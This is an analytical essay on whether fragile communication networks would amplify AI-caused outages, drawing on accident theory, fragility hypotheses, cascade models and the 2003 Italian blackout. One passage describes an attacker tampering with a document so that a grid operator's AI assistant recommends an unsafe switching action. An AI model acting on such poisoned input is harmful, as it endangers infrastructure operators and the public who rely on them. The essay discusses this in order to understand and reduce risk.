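# Would fragile communication networks amplify failures and mistakes caused by AI?

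## What the claim says and how communication networks fail

The claim is that fragile communication networks would make failures caused by AI spread further and last longer. Emergency services, air traffic control, banks and governments all rely on communication networks. These networks include the cables, radio links, satellites and exchanges that carry messages, the systems that route traffic and look up addresses, and the cloud services that much of this now runs on.

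In a hypothetical failure, a telephone company lets an AI agent (an AI system that acts through software tools as well as producing text) tune its network at night. The agent misreads a traffic report as showing that a link is idle, and withdraws the routes that use it. The link was carrying the company's own management traffic. Within seconds, calls and data stop in three cities. The engineers see a burst of alarms and then nothing, because the alarms travelled over the same network. They know which single command would fix the problem, but they can't send it. The company pays for out-of-band access, a separate route for reaching equipment when the main network is down, but the supplier of that route leases fibre from the company itself, so that route is down too and somebody has to drive to the site. Repairing a mistake that took a second takes five hours, most of them spent on the road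 and at locked doors.

Only the first step in this scenario needs AI. In 2021 a faulty maintenance command cut off Facebook's data centres, and Facebook (2021) reported sending engineers to the buildings because normal and out-of-band access were both down. The first step is also plausible. Telecom networks increasingly use AI agents to produce control decisions, according to *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026), and the industry grades networks on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5.

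### The layers of a network

A communication network consists of several systems built on top of one another, and a fault in any of them looks much the same to a caller who has lost service.

Physical links are the lowest layer of a communication network. Submarine cables carry over 99 per cent of international internet traffic, according to *When digital systems fail* (2026), a report that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, published with two partners. Typically, fishing gear cuts a cable, traffic crowds onto the remaining routes, and the owners wait for one of the world's few repair ships. Repairs in international waters have repeatedly taken three to six weeks.

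The control plane is the part of a network that determines where traffic goes, not the part that carries it. Each router, a machine that forwards traffic, holds a table of destinations and the next step towards each. Routers at the edge of a network use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell other networks which addresses they can reach. The control plane commonly fails when an engineer mistypes a route or a script deletes one, which sends traffic to the wrong place or nowhere. Spare fibre doesn't help because the existing cables are still intact.

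Another layer is the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a bank's web address into the numerical address that routers need. If the DNS record is wrong, or the server that holds it becomes unreachable, customers cannot find the bank's computers even though those computers are still running.

Cloud services are computers that organisations rent in other firms' data centres. Health services keep patient records there, and emergency alerts can depend on the same buildings as shopping websites. Data centres can overheat, and the ITU report's list of failures includes Oracle and Google Cloud sites in London that ran short of cooling in hot weather in 2022.

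All of these layers need electricity. Radio masts and exchanges have batteries, and larger sites have generators, but they usually fail when a power cut outlasts these backups. The sudden loss of 15 gigawatts in Spain in 2025 knocked out telecommunications across Spain and Portugal. Grid operators in turn need working communications to coordinate a restart, a mutual need that engineers call an interdependency. A 2001 paper, *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, used the 1998 failure of a telecommunications satellite to show that trouble in one infrastructure affects others.

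### How trouble spreads

Fragility is the tendency of a system to lose much of its function after a small disturbance. Whether today's networks are fragile depends on the disturbance. The ITU report describes digital infrastructure as both more robust and more fragile. Decades of investment in spare capacity let it absorb a failed server or a cut fibre, but a large enough shock can spread across systems faster and further than any single operator can control. A single bad command is a small act, but it can cause a large shock because spare routers offer no protection if they all execute it.

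A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. The definition used by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, requires a shared root cause. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also requires the failures to happen close enough together in time to put the system's task in doubt. Two hypothetical communication links might each be down one per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together for less than an hour a year. If one outage in ten has a cause that affects both links, they are down together for about nine and a half hours a year. *Common cause failures*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter, warns that a classical reliability model can therefore dangerously underestimate the risk.

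A cascading failure is a sequence in which the failure of one part causes or worsens the failure of others. CIPedia's *Cascading Failure*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure terms, defines it more narrowly as a disruption in one infrastructure that breaks a component in a second and so disrupts the second as well. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper on how AI failures might grow into catastrophes, caution that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. If two phone companies lose service on the same morning, one may have brought down the other, or both may have installed the same faulty AI model. A barrier between the companies would help against a cascade but not against a shared faulty model, in which case the companies would need different models.

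In sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, a system is tightly coupled when one part affects the next quickly and with little slack for correction. The encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* lists four features of such systems: processing cannot wait, the order of steps cannot change, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment and staff. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) attributes the safety of air traffic control to deliberate decoupling, which divides airspace into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. When a routing change reaches every router in seconds, network operators have no time to correct a mistake before it spreads.

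Amplification is an increase in the reach or duration of a failure beyond what the first fault alone would have caused. It can be expressed as a ratio. For natural hazards, in the ITU report's estimate, a disruption ultimately affects up to ten times as many people as were first exposed. A software error may not behave the same way, because it doesn't physically damage masts.

### Four claims

Arguments about AI and networks often run together four claims that need separate evidence.

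One version of the claim is that AI makes faults more common, because agents make many changes and some are wrong. AI could also plausibly make faults less common. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents outperform traditional methods at detecting faults, and a fault that staff catch early may never become an outage.

The speed claim is that AI makes faults unfold faster. *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), contrasts physical failures, which spread over hours and give operators time to respond, with AI-mediated ones, which may spread as fast as automated systems act. Pace matters only relative to the time containment takes, which the review measures from the onset of the trouble, through detection, interpretation and approval, to confirmation that it has stopped spreading. If a bad change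 spreads to ten routers a minute and staff need twenty minutes to stop it, it reaches 200 routers. At twice the pace it reaches 400, but only 100 if an automatic check stops it after five minutes.

The claim about reach is that networks carry faults to places the original error did not directly affect. AI may add to this by creating new links. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, describes AI systems as new nodes and connections that can open new pathways for disruption.

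The repair claim is that losing communications slows recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a loop in which a communications failure hinders coordination, poor coordination delays repairs, and the delay prolongs the failure.

The frequency and speed claims are about AI, while the reach and repair claims are mostly about networks, and someone could have tested them in 1995. A network that doubles the reach of every fault also doubles the reach of a technician's typing error, so its fragility alone gives no special reason to worry about AI. That would require either that networks amplify AI's faults more than human ones, perhaps because those faults move faster or because the same model runs in many places, or that the use of AI makes the networks themselves more fragile.

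### Frequency, reach and duration

A simple piece of accounting keeps the claims apart:

expected harm = frequency of faults × reach × duration

Multiplying frequency (faults per year), reach (people cut off per fault) and duration (hours) gives the person-hours of service lost per year. There is no separate factor for speed, which mainly affects reach because a faster fault spreads further before anyone stops it.

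Suppose a phone company has ten faults a year, each of which cuts off 20,000 people for four hours. The harm is 800,000 person-hours of lost service. The company then brings in AI, which halves the number of faults to five. But each fault now cuts off 40,000 people, and repairs take six hours because the engineers more often lose their own access. The harm is now 1.2 million person-hours, 1.5 times as much as before (0.5 × 2 × 1.5).

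This company's managers can correctly report that AI halved the number of outages even though, as its critics point out, the outages got worse. Neither fact alone shows whether customers are better off. Each outage now has twice the reach and takes 50% longer to repair, so the number of outages would have to fall to a third of its old level just to keep the total harm the same.

The formula multiplies averages, so it understates the harm when the widest outages are also the longest, as they probably are if a wide outage disables the engineers' own tools. Suppose nine outages each cut off 1,000 people for an hour and a tenth cuts off 100,000 people for ten hours. Average reach times average duration gives about 20,700 person-hours per outage. The true average is 100,900, almost five times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth outage. The formula also gives every hour equal weight,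 although a hospital whose batteries last four hours loses far more in the fifth hour than in the first.

### Direct and indirect causes

In the imagined case, the AI is a direct cause because the agent itself withdrew the routes, and a log would record that it did. The damage an agent can do this way depends on its permissions. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation* contrasts reading a performance counter with shutting down a radio cell that serves emergency services, and finds no standard that grades AI agents' decisions by how critical they are.

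AI can cause outages indirectly by changing how people work. Suppose engineers make 1,000 network changes a month and one of them causes an outage. AI tools let the same team make 3,000 changes, each half as likely to cause an outage. Outages still rise to 1.5 a month. The number rises further if reviewers hurry because they have three times as much to read. Staff who seldom fix faults by hand may also get slower at it, which lengthens repairs. In each of these cases a person approved the change, so the company will probably record the outage as human error.

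AI-driven failures are therefore hard to count, and can be either undercounted or overcounted. Thapa and colleagues describe "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use for troubleshooting or writing code without their employer's approval or any record. Outages that begin this way will not be attributed to AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, noted in a commentary on cloud dependence that many of the outages it had listed stemmed from errors or unknown causes. People may also blame AI for failures that have other causes. The trade outlet CybersecAsia reported a consultancy's forecast, from February 2026, that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The accompanying commentary listed a well-meaning engineer, a flawed update script and a misplaced decimal point as possible causes. All three caused network outages long before AI agents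 existed, and critics answered that such predictions overstate AI's part and overlook older weaknesses in how organisations run their systems.

### What would count as evidence

Each claim has its own test, and most of the tests need a comparison.

| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes faults more frequent | Operators that adopt AI have more outages than similar operators that do not | Outages fall after adoption, with no change in how operators report them |
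| AI makes faults faster | Bad changes by AI agents reach more equipment before containment than bad changes by people | Automatic checks stop agents' bad changes as early as people's, or earlier |
| Networks carry faults further | Services with no fault of their own stop because a network they use has failed | Failures stay where they began, or services that fail together turn out to share a flaw |
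| Lost communications slow the repair | Repairs take longer when a fault cuts off the engineers than when a fault of similar size does not | Repair times are the same in both cases |

Evidence is thinnest on how far failures spread. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues kept for their review, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence and only 23 with the spread of AI-mediated failures between systems. They attribute the shortage to the difficulty of observing such cascades. The number of papers doesn't measure how often cascades happen, so the gap supports neither side. A good safety record may not fill that gap, because if most of the harm comes from one outage in ten, or one in a thousand, an operator can run AI agents for several quiet years and learn a good deal about how often failures happen but almost nothing about how far they can spread.

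## Theoretical arguments for and against amplification

Few cascades have been observed, so people who expect networks to amplify AI's failures argue mostly from general theories of how systems fail. Most of those theories came from studies of nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and supply chains, so each needs checking before anyone applies it to a phone network with an AI agent in it.

### Accidents that nobody foresees

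Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book that grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, argued that more warnings and safeguards cannot make some systems safe. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators.
2. In a complex system, two or more small failures will occasionally interact in a way that nobody anticipated, and defeat the safeguards.
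3. In a tightly coupled system, the trouble spreads before the operators understand it.
4. So a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its designers and staff are.

A complex system, in the narrow sense used here, has feedback loops and shared connections, and its operators must work out what is happening from indirect readings. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because engineers can understand a failure even when they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another lecturer can stand in for an absent one.

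According to *Accidents, Normal*, four failures coincided at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half the core melted, and all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

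A phone network run partly by AI fits this description fairly well. Routing changes take effect in seconds, engineers monitor the network through messages it carries, and the AI agent is another part whose behaviour they may not understand. The late arrival at Three Mile Island could see the plant's readings, but when a network fails, the person who would spot the mistake may be in another city with no readings to look at.

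But normal accident theory gives no accident rate, and Perrow himself considered normal accidents rare. Preventable failures of a single component are far more common. He didn't count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as normal accidents, because in each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes. By that standard, if an AI agent cut off three cities because nobody had limited its permissions, that wouldn't be a normal accident either. Tight coupling may explain why the damage spread, but the accident was avoidable.

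Perrow also thought catastrophes were hard to produce. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 domestic chemical releases over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None caused a comparable disaster, because other conditions, such as a nearby population without warning, were missing. Bad network changes may be similar, since many presumably affect a link that has a working spare or that few people are using at the time.

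Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" were more hopeful. They studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, and found that these organisations did dangerous work with few serious accidents. They credited a shared commitment to safety, local staff's authority to act in a crisis, learning from near misses, and plenty of redundancy. If they are right, good management can keep even a complex, tightly coupled system safe, and a well-run phone company could use AI agents with little risk of cascading failures.

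Dulac and colleagues answer that these organisations weren't running complex, tightly coupled systems in the first place. They point to air traffic control, which is deliberately decoupled, and to aircraft carriers, which can delay or divert their aircraft in peacetime. The researchers themselves reported that staff knew almost everything technical about their work, which is hardly true of a company running an AI model. Even the celebrated local authority was narrow, since the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing but not authorise one. A phone company could copy this by letting any engineer or AI agent halt a change while allowing very few to start one.

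Dulac and colleagues are also unconvinced by redundancy. They describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals out of each. But they think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he treated redundancy as the only engineering remedy when designers can also simplify a system or decouple its parts.

Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, came close to agreeing: he recommended splitting risky systems into units joined by monitored links, even if this made them somewhat less efficient. For communication networks, the old dispute therefore depends largely on whether operators have decoupled them. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) thought that communications, finance and transport were becoming more concentrated when less concentration would have been safer.

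Deciding who should be in charge during a failure is harder. Tight coupling favours central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, but complexity favours local control, because only staff on the spot can make sense of an odd interaction. *Accidents, Normal* offers no clear solution except an expensive redesign. A communications failure makes the dilemma worse, because headquarters can no longer see the equipment and technicians on site can't ask permission to work on it.

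### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, extends the worry from single systems to whole societies. The dangerous kind of complexity, on this account, is dependence on a growing number of other systems, each of which has to work. If a system needs *N* components, fails when any one of them fails, and the failures are independent, then

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

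where F₁ is the chance that the first component fails, and so on. Suppose each component has a one per cent chance of failing in a given year. A system that needs three of them has about a 3 per cent chance of stopping. A system that needs fifty has a chance of about 39 per cent, although no component has become any less reliable.

Manheim uses farming as an example. An old family farm needed people, a blacksmith and draught animals, and could often borrow from a neighbour if one of these was missing. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and an internet connection to remote servers. If the servers go down, a dairy farmer may not know what feed is in stock.

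The prediction that fragility will keep growing depends on three assumptions. The first is that technology will keep sacrificing resilience for efficiency in at least one critical system, such as communications. The second is that economic growth will not make resources so abundant that robustness becomes easy to afford. The third is that some weaknesses will stay hidden until they cause a failure. Manheim concludes that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain, but accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of these assumptions is false.

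Collapse also has three preconditions. Society must have no simpler system to go back to, perhaps because firms have scrapped the old equipment and the people who could use it have retired. Failures must be rare enough that people build far more than they could maintain or replace. The failures must also either trigger one another or come from a single shared weakness. In 2011, for example, a tsunami shut a factory in Japan, and carmakers learned that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from it.

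Firms have little reason to fix fragile networks on their own, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage its failure does to others. Suppose an outage has a one per cent chance of happening each year and would cost a phone company $10 million and everyone else $100 million. A backup link that prevents it is worth $100,000 a year to the company and $1.1 million a year to society as a whole. If the link costs $500,000 a year, a sensible company won't buy it, even though society would gain.

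Manheim adds that moderate spending on safety can backfire because it makes failures less common, so people build larger and more closely connected systems before the next failure. AI that prevents small outages could have the same effect. A company that sees fewer outages might conclude that its network is robust and connect more services to it.

The hypothesis is named after Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably prevent crime, there is little global governance, and a few people would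 destroy civilisation if they could. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Manheim argues that collapse does not require a single catastrophic technology (Bostrom's "black ball"), because beneficial and mixed technologies (white and grey balls) can together make society too fragile to survive. Bostrom considers much stronger policing and global government, which might stop somebody from building a bomb. But police surveillance would not stop a thousand firms from each dropping a backup to save money. Manheim instead wants more investment in technologies that promote resilience.

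Accidents caused by AI fit Manheim's account better than Bostrom's, since nobody needs to intend them. But Manheim concedes that modern computer networks aren't fragile in this way, because engineers designed them to cope with failures. Fault-tolerant distributed computing may even improve both efficiency and robustness, against the general trend.

Manheim answers that engineers design for the faults they expect, then trim the backups to the minimum those faults require. They expect routers to fail, but may not expect an AI agent to send a mistaken command that is correctly written and properly authorised. However, operators have had decades to learn from people's mistaken commands. Engineers could test how well a network guards against such commands by sending them to a copy of it and counting how many it rejects.

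### From a local fault to a catastrophe

A network that accepts a bad command may still contain the damage. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path from local disruption to global catastrophe into stages, each of which needs its own evidence.

The initiating event could be an AI malfunction, misuse or an organisation's own mistake. How much harm it does depends on what relies on the failed part. A small fault in an exchange that handles emergency calls can do more harm than the complete loss of an isolated office network.

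The next stage is propagation, in which the disruption spreads to services that depend on the failed part, though it can also stop, branch or reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that interconnection alone doesn't establish that a failure will spread. They cite Buldyrev and colleagues' mathematical model, in which coupled networks are more vulnerable than separate ones, but they want evidence about real dependencies and safeguards before anyone applies the model to infrastructure.

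Feedback can also prolong an outage, as when a communications failure delays the repair of communications. The added delay may be limited. Suppose a repair would normally take four hours, and each hour of outage adds half an hour of work. The first four hours add two, those two add one, and so on, for a total of eight hours, double the original repair time. If each hour of outage added a full hour of work, the repair would never be finished unless somebody broke the loop, for instance by driving to the site with a satellite phone.

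The last stage is loss of coordination. A country may still have its engineers, spare parts and generators but be unable to get them to the right place, because people can't reach each other or disagree about who is in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that safeguards which look separate may rely on the same communications, so planners learn more from what each safeguard depends on than from how many there are. For example, a single outage could disable three emergency plans if they all begin with a conference call.

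A fault must pass through all of these stages before it breaks down coordination. If half of all faults spread, half of those seriously delay their own repair, and half of those delays break down coordination, only one fault in eight would have that effect. These odds are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no real estimates. Readers can use their framework to find steps missing from an alarming scenario, but not to judge how likely the scenario is.

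They also warn against treating a catastrophe as an existential outcome, which they define as human extinction or the permanent loss of either the capacity for a viable civilisation or meaningful human influence over the future. Severe disasters in the past caused enormous losses without any of these. Failing to recover by a chosen date isn't enough either, because recovery may come later. A month without telephones or banking could kill many people, but calling it existential also requires explaining why the survivors could never rebuild.

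### Four ways AI could spread failures

Sienicki and Sienicki's stages would apply to a flood as well as to a faulty AI model. Thapa and colleagues, who work at the Australian research agency CSIRO, deal more directly with what AI changes. Their review identifies four mechanisms by which failures could pass between infrastructure systems. It is about security and covers accidental failures only where they are relevant to it, so many of its examples begin with an attacker, but in most of these an honest mistake could have the same effect.

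Interdependency is the most familiar mechanism of amplification. Infrastructure systems already depend on one another through physical supplies, data links, shared locations and less tangible ties, and AI adds connections in software. In the review's example, an attacker tampers with a document used by an electricity company's AI assistant. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which delays containment. An out-of-date manual could start the same sequence without an attacker.

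The next mechanism, faster timescales, requires every step along the path to be automated. If a bad forecast reaches a second company in a millisecond but waits there for a manager's approval, the failure can't spread further until the manager approves the forecast.

Shared models can also cause widespread failures, because one bad update can reach every operator that uses the same model or supplier. Even a perfectly robust communication network would not protect against such a common-cause failure, and it might spread the failure faster by delivering the update promptly.

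In the mechanism most specific to automation, protective agents reinforce a disturbance that they should dampen. The review describes this general problem. For example, two AI agents might each protect part of a network from congestion. The first moves traffic off a busy link and into the second agent's part of the network. The second detects a surge and sends the traffic back. Each response is sensible by itself, but together they keep the network unstable.

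Safeguards caused accidents long before AI. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the disaster. These cases don't show that safeguards do more harm than good, because histories of accidents leave out the meltdowns that safeguards prevented.

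Thapa and colleagues call the evidence for all this sparse, and write only that AI "plausibly" introduces new connections between systems. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) likewise describes research on interacting AI agents as just beginning, and it identifies risks largely by constructing scenarios about an electricity grid and a welfare system. Well-made scenarios can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

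### Network failure as a brake

Fragility might even limit the damage that AI does. The argument is simple:

1. An AI agent that runs on a remote server needs the network to send its commands.
2. When the network fails, the commands stop arriving.
3. An agent whose commands don't arrive can't do any further harm.
4. So an agent that breaks the network also stops itself.

This argument has some merit. The hypothetical agent that cut off three cities could not have cut off a fourth if its own connection depended on the links it had already cut. A robust network would have carried all of its bad commands.

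A network failure that stops an AI's error from spreading can also block remote repair. Suppose an agent sends a faulty setting to ten radio masts a minute. On a robust network, staff notice after 20 minutes, when 200 masts are out of service, and restore them all remotely in half an hour, for a total of 100 mast-hours of lost service. On a fragile network, the fault cuts the agent off after three minutes, with only 30 masts affected. But the engineers lose their connection too, and driving to the sites takes five hours, so the total is 150 mast-hours. The failure reduces the number of affected masts by 85 per cent but still leaves people worse off, even before counting anyone who lost service for other reasons when the network failed. With these numbers, cutting the agent off helps only if the repair takes less than three hours and 20 minutes.

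The argument also depends on where the AI runs. If the agent's software runs inside the exchange, a network failure may prevent its supervisors from intervening while leaving the agent in control of the equipment.

Stopping the agent may not stop the damage, since any network routes it deleted will stay deleted. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that switching off a dangerous AI can work well for a single model on known machines, but may do little once other people and systems have acted on its outputs. And if an ambulance service relies on AI to choose its driving routes, losing the AI is a second failure.

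Engineers can get most of the benefit without a fragile network. They can require an agent to receive a regular signal before it may continue, and set the equipment to return to its last working configuration if contact is lost. Because these safeguards are designed and tested, they are much more reliable for stopping an agent than accidental network failures, which will also happen when the connection is needed.

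### Diversity and faster repair

Diversity is a better-grounded reason to doubt that failures will spread. If phone companies use different equipment and AI models, a command that wrecks one network may have no effect on another. Perrow argues for building systems out of modules for the same reason, that a failure in one module should stay there.

Using different AI models across networks can be worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the number of failures, because some networks keep working when one fails. Suppose four companies each serve a quarter of the population, and each has one bad AI update a year, at a different time, that cuts off all its customers for an hour. The average person loses one hour of service a year. If all four companies use the same model, and it has one bad update a year, the average person still loses one hour, but everyone loses the same hour. During that hour,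 nobody can borrow a neighbour's phone, emergency services have no second network to fall back on, and the engineers can't ring one another.

Buying from different companies also doesn't guarantee diversity. The carmakers had several paint suppliers, but the pigment came from one factory. Manheim notes that the Spectre security flaw affected processors from across the industry because their designers had all used the same basic technique to speed them up. AI models from different companies may likewise make the same mistakes, and researchers can measure this overlap directly.

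The other main argument against amplification is that AI may speed up detection and repair more than it speeds up failure. In principle, quick enough containment can more than offset a faster fault. Thapa and colleagues accept that AI can help sort alerts, investigate anomalies and summarise incidents, but add that a fast detector may still fail in practice if it produces too many false alarms or gives operators no clear way to act.

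AI repair tools may need the network that has failed. An AI assistant in a distant data centre could save an engineer an hour on every small fault but be unreachable during a large outage. Average repair times would then improve, but the worst outages would be no shorter, or would last longer if engineers had forgotten how to make repairs without the assistant. The argument that AI limits amplification by speeding up repairs is therefore strong only where the tools run locally or have their own connection.

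### Premises that evidence could settle

Some of the premises can't be tested. The claim that every part of a system can fail is close to a truism. Perrow's "sooner or later" and Manheim's "indefinitely" set no deadline, so no number of years without a failure could refute them. They are reasons to look for danger, but they can't support a forecast about the next decade.

The premises about particular networks, however, can be tested. An operator can test for tight coupling by timing how quickly a change spreads and how long staff need to stop it. Engineers can use a map of dependencies to predict whether a fault in one service will bring down another, then check by disconnecting a link on purpose. They could use the same exercise to find out whether the backup route is really separate, where the AI agents run, and what the equipment does when it loses contact with them.

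Studies of past outages can help if they include networks that didn't fail. *Accidents, Normal* criticizes investigators for blaming an accident on two conditions found at the scene without checking whether other plants had both conditions but no accident. Likewise, an investigator who finds that an outage involved an AI agent and a shared data centre should check how many companies have both but haven't had an outage.

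To check whether networks amplify AI's mistakes more than human ones, engineers could introduce the same bad command into a test network twice, once through an AI agent and once through a technician's console, and record how far it spreads and how long the repair takes. If the results match, the amplification doesn't depend on who sent the command. If the agent's command spreads further, engineers should be able to find the reason in the logs. The agent may have repeated the command on more machines before anyone noticed, or skipped a check that the console would have imposed. This test wouldn't measure how often agents send bad commands on working networks, which engineers can learn only from operators' records.

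## Mathematical models of cascading failure

Operators' records only cover past outages, so researchers also use mathematical models to estimate how far a new fault would spread. Linking two networks makes both more fragile in some models and more robust in others, depending on a few assumptions that engineers can check on a real network.

### The branching model

The simplest model treats a cascade like a family tree. Each failure directly causes λ (lambda) further failures on average, each of those causes λ more, and so on. If λ is below 1, one initial fault leads to an expected total, counting itself, of

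1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

The expected total is 2 failures when λ is 0.5 and 10 when λ is 0.9. The formula is a kind of amplification ratio, though it counts failed parts rather than people or hours.

A small rise in λ matters most when λ is already close to 1. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the expected total number of failures from 2 to 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20, and at 0.99 the total reaches 100. When λ is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and a cascade either dies out by chance or spreads until no parts are left to fail.

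At λ = 0.9, most cascades are much smaller than the average of 10 failures. If the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard assumption for rare independent events, about 41 per cent of initial faults cause no further failure, and more than half of cascades end with two failures or fewer in total. Rare cascades with dozens or hundreds of failures raise the average.

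In the branching model, AI that prevents some faults but speeds the spread of others can reduce total failures on a robust network without reducing them on a fragile one. A company with a fragile network, with ten initial faults a year and a λ of 0.9, can expect 100 failed parts a year. If it brings in AI that halves the number of initial faults but raises λ to 0.95, because faults now move faster, it still expects 100 failed parts (5 × 20). A company with a more robust network, with ten initial faults a year and a λ of 0.5, expects 20 failed parts. The same AI, with the same 0.05 rise in λ, cuts that to about 11.

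In real networks, λ changes during a cascade. The first failures use up spare capacity, which makes later ones more likely, while engineers who notice the trouble lower λ. The branching model also leaves out the network's layout, so it treats a fault at a busy exchange the same as one at the edge of the network.

### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, *Nature*, 2010) models a power network and a communication network with the same number of nodes. Each power station needs one particular communication node for control, and that node needs the same station for electricity, so if either fails, both do. A node also fails if it is outside its network's "giant component", the one connected cluster that still contains a sizeable share of the network's nodes.

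A cascade runs as follows:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and their partner communication nodes fail with them.
2. Without those stations, the power network breaks into clusters. Stations outside the giant component stop working, and so do their partners.
3. The communication network has different links, so these losses break it in different places. Nodes cut off from its giant component fail and take their power stations down.
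4. Those losses break up the power network again, and the damage passes back and forth until nothing more breaks off or nothing is left.

Buldyrev and colleagues solved the model for networks with random links. Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, *k* the average number of links per node (the average degree), and *M* the share of all nodes still working at the end. Their equations then reduce to

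one network alone: M = p(1 − e^(−kM))

two coupled networks: M = p(1 − e^(−kM))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. The expression is squared because a node in the coupled system needs such a link in both networks.

If *p* is too low, the only solution is M = 0. Buldyrev and colleagues compared the thresholds for single and coupled networks in a 2009 draft. A single random network holds together while its surviving nodes keep an average of more than 1 link each, but a coupled pair needs about 2.45. With an average degree of 4, the fraction of nodes that must survive is therefore 1/4 for a single network and 2.4554/4, or about 0.61, for a coupled pair. This means a network can lose almost 75 per cent of its nodes at random before it falls apart if it is alone, but only about 39 per cent if it is coupled.

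The coupled system also collapses abruptly, whereas the giant component of a single network shrinks smoothly to nothing as the network loses nodes. In the coupled pair with an average degree of 4, about 31 per cent of nodes still work just above the threshold, and none work just below it.

The collapse can take many stages to become obvious. If 40 per cent of nodes fail at the start, slightly more than the pair can survive, the equations give a working share of 53 per cent after the first stage, then 43, 39 and 36. The share then falls by only about two percentage points per stage for several stages. It reaches zero after about fifteen stages, although someone watching during the slow decline could reasonably think that the worst was over.

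Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, protect a single network against random failures because most of these failures hit other nodes. In the coupled model, hubs make the networks more vulnerable, because a hub may depend on a partner with hardly any links and fail when that partner does.

Buldyrev and colleagues write that losing a very small fraction of nodes can break up the whole system, but this is true only when nodes have few connections. An initial loss of about 6 per cent of nodes would be enough in networks with an average of 2.6 connections per node, while at an average of 4 it takes 39 per cent.

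The model's harshest assumption is that a node fails completely as soon as its partner does. The model leaves out batteries, manual control and repair crews, and the only useful thing communications do during the cascade is keep power stations running. Whether the result applies to real infrastructure depends mostly on this assumption, for which the paper cites a real blackout as evidence.

### The Italian blackout of 2003

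On 28 September 2003, almost all of mainland Italy and Sicily lost power. Buldyrev and colleagues say that the shutdown of power stations knocked out internet nodes, which in turn shut down more power stations, citing *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008). That study reports that communication failures hampered the grid's control system while operators were restoring power, but not that they shut down power stations. It simulated only the effect of faults in Italy's high-voltage grid on the internet network used by Italian researchers, and found that a fault could do proportionally more damage to that network than to the grid.

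The official inquiry came from UCTE, the association of grid operators in continental Europe. UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives this sequence:

- At 03:01, a heavily loaded Swiss power line sagged too close to a tree and shut off. Its load moved to other lines, and a second Swiss line began to overheat.
- The second line could safely carry the overload for about 15 minutes. The Swiss operators didn't know about this limit.
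- At 03:11, they telephoned Rome and asked for a cut of 300 megawatts in Italy's imports. The cut took effect ten minutes later and was too small.
- At 03:25, the second line sagged into a tree. Within about 12 seconds, the remaining connections had shut off and Italy was on its own.
- Generators in Italy began to trip. Two and a half minutes after the separation, the grid collapsed.

Lost communications played no part in this sequence. The telephone worked, but the Swiss operators asked for too little. The appropriate response was to shut down Italian pumping stations, which were using about 3,500 megawatts to move water uphill. UCTE's list of reasons why 21 large thermal generating units stopped before the final collapse includes turbine faults, low grid frequency and overheated exhaust gas, but not a loss of communications.

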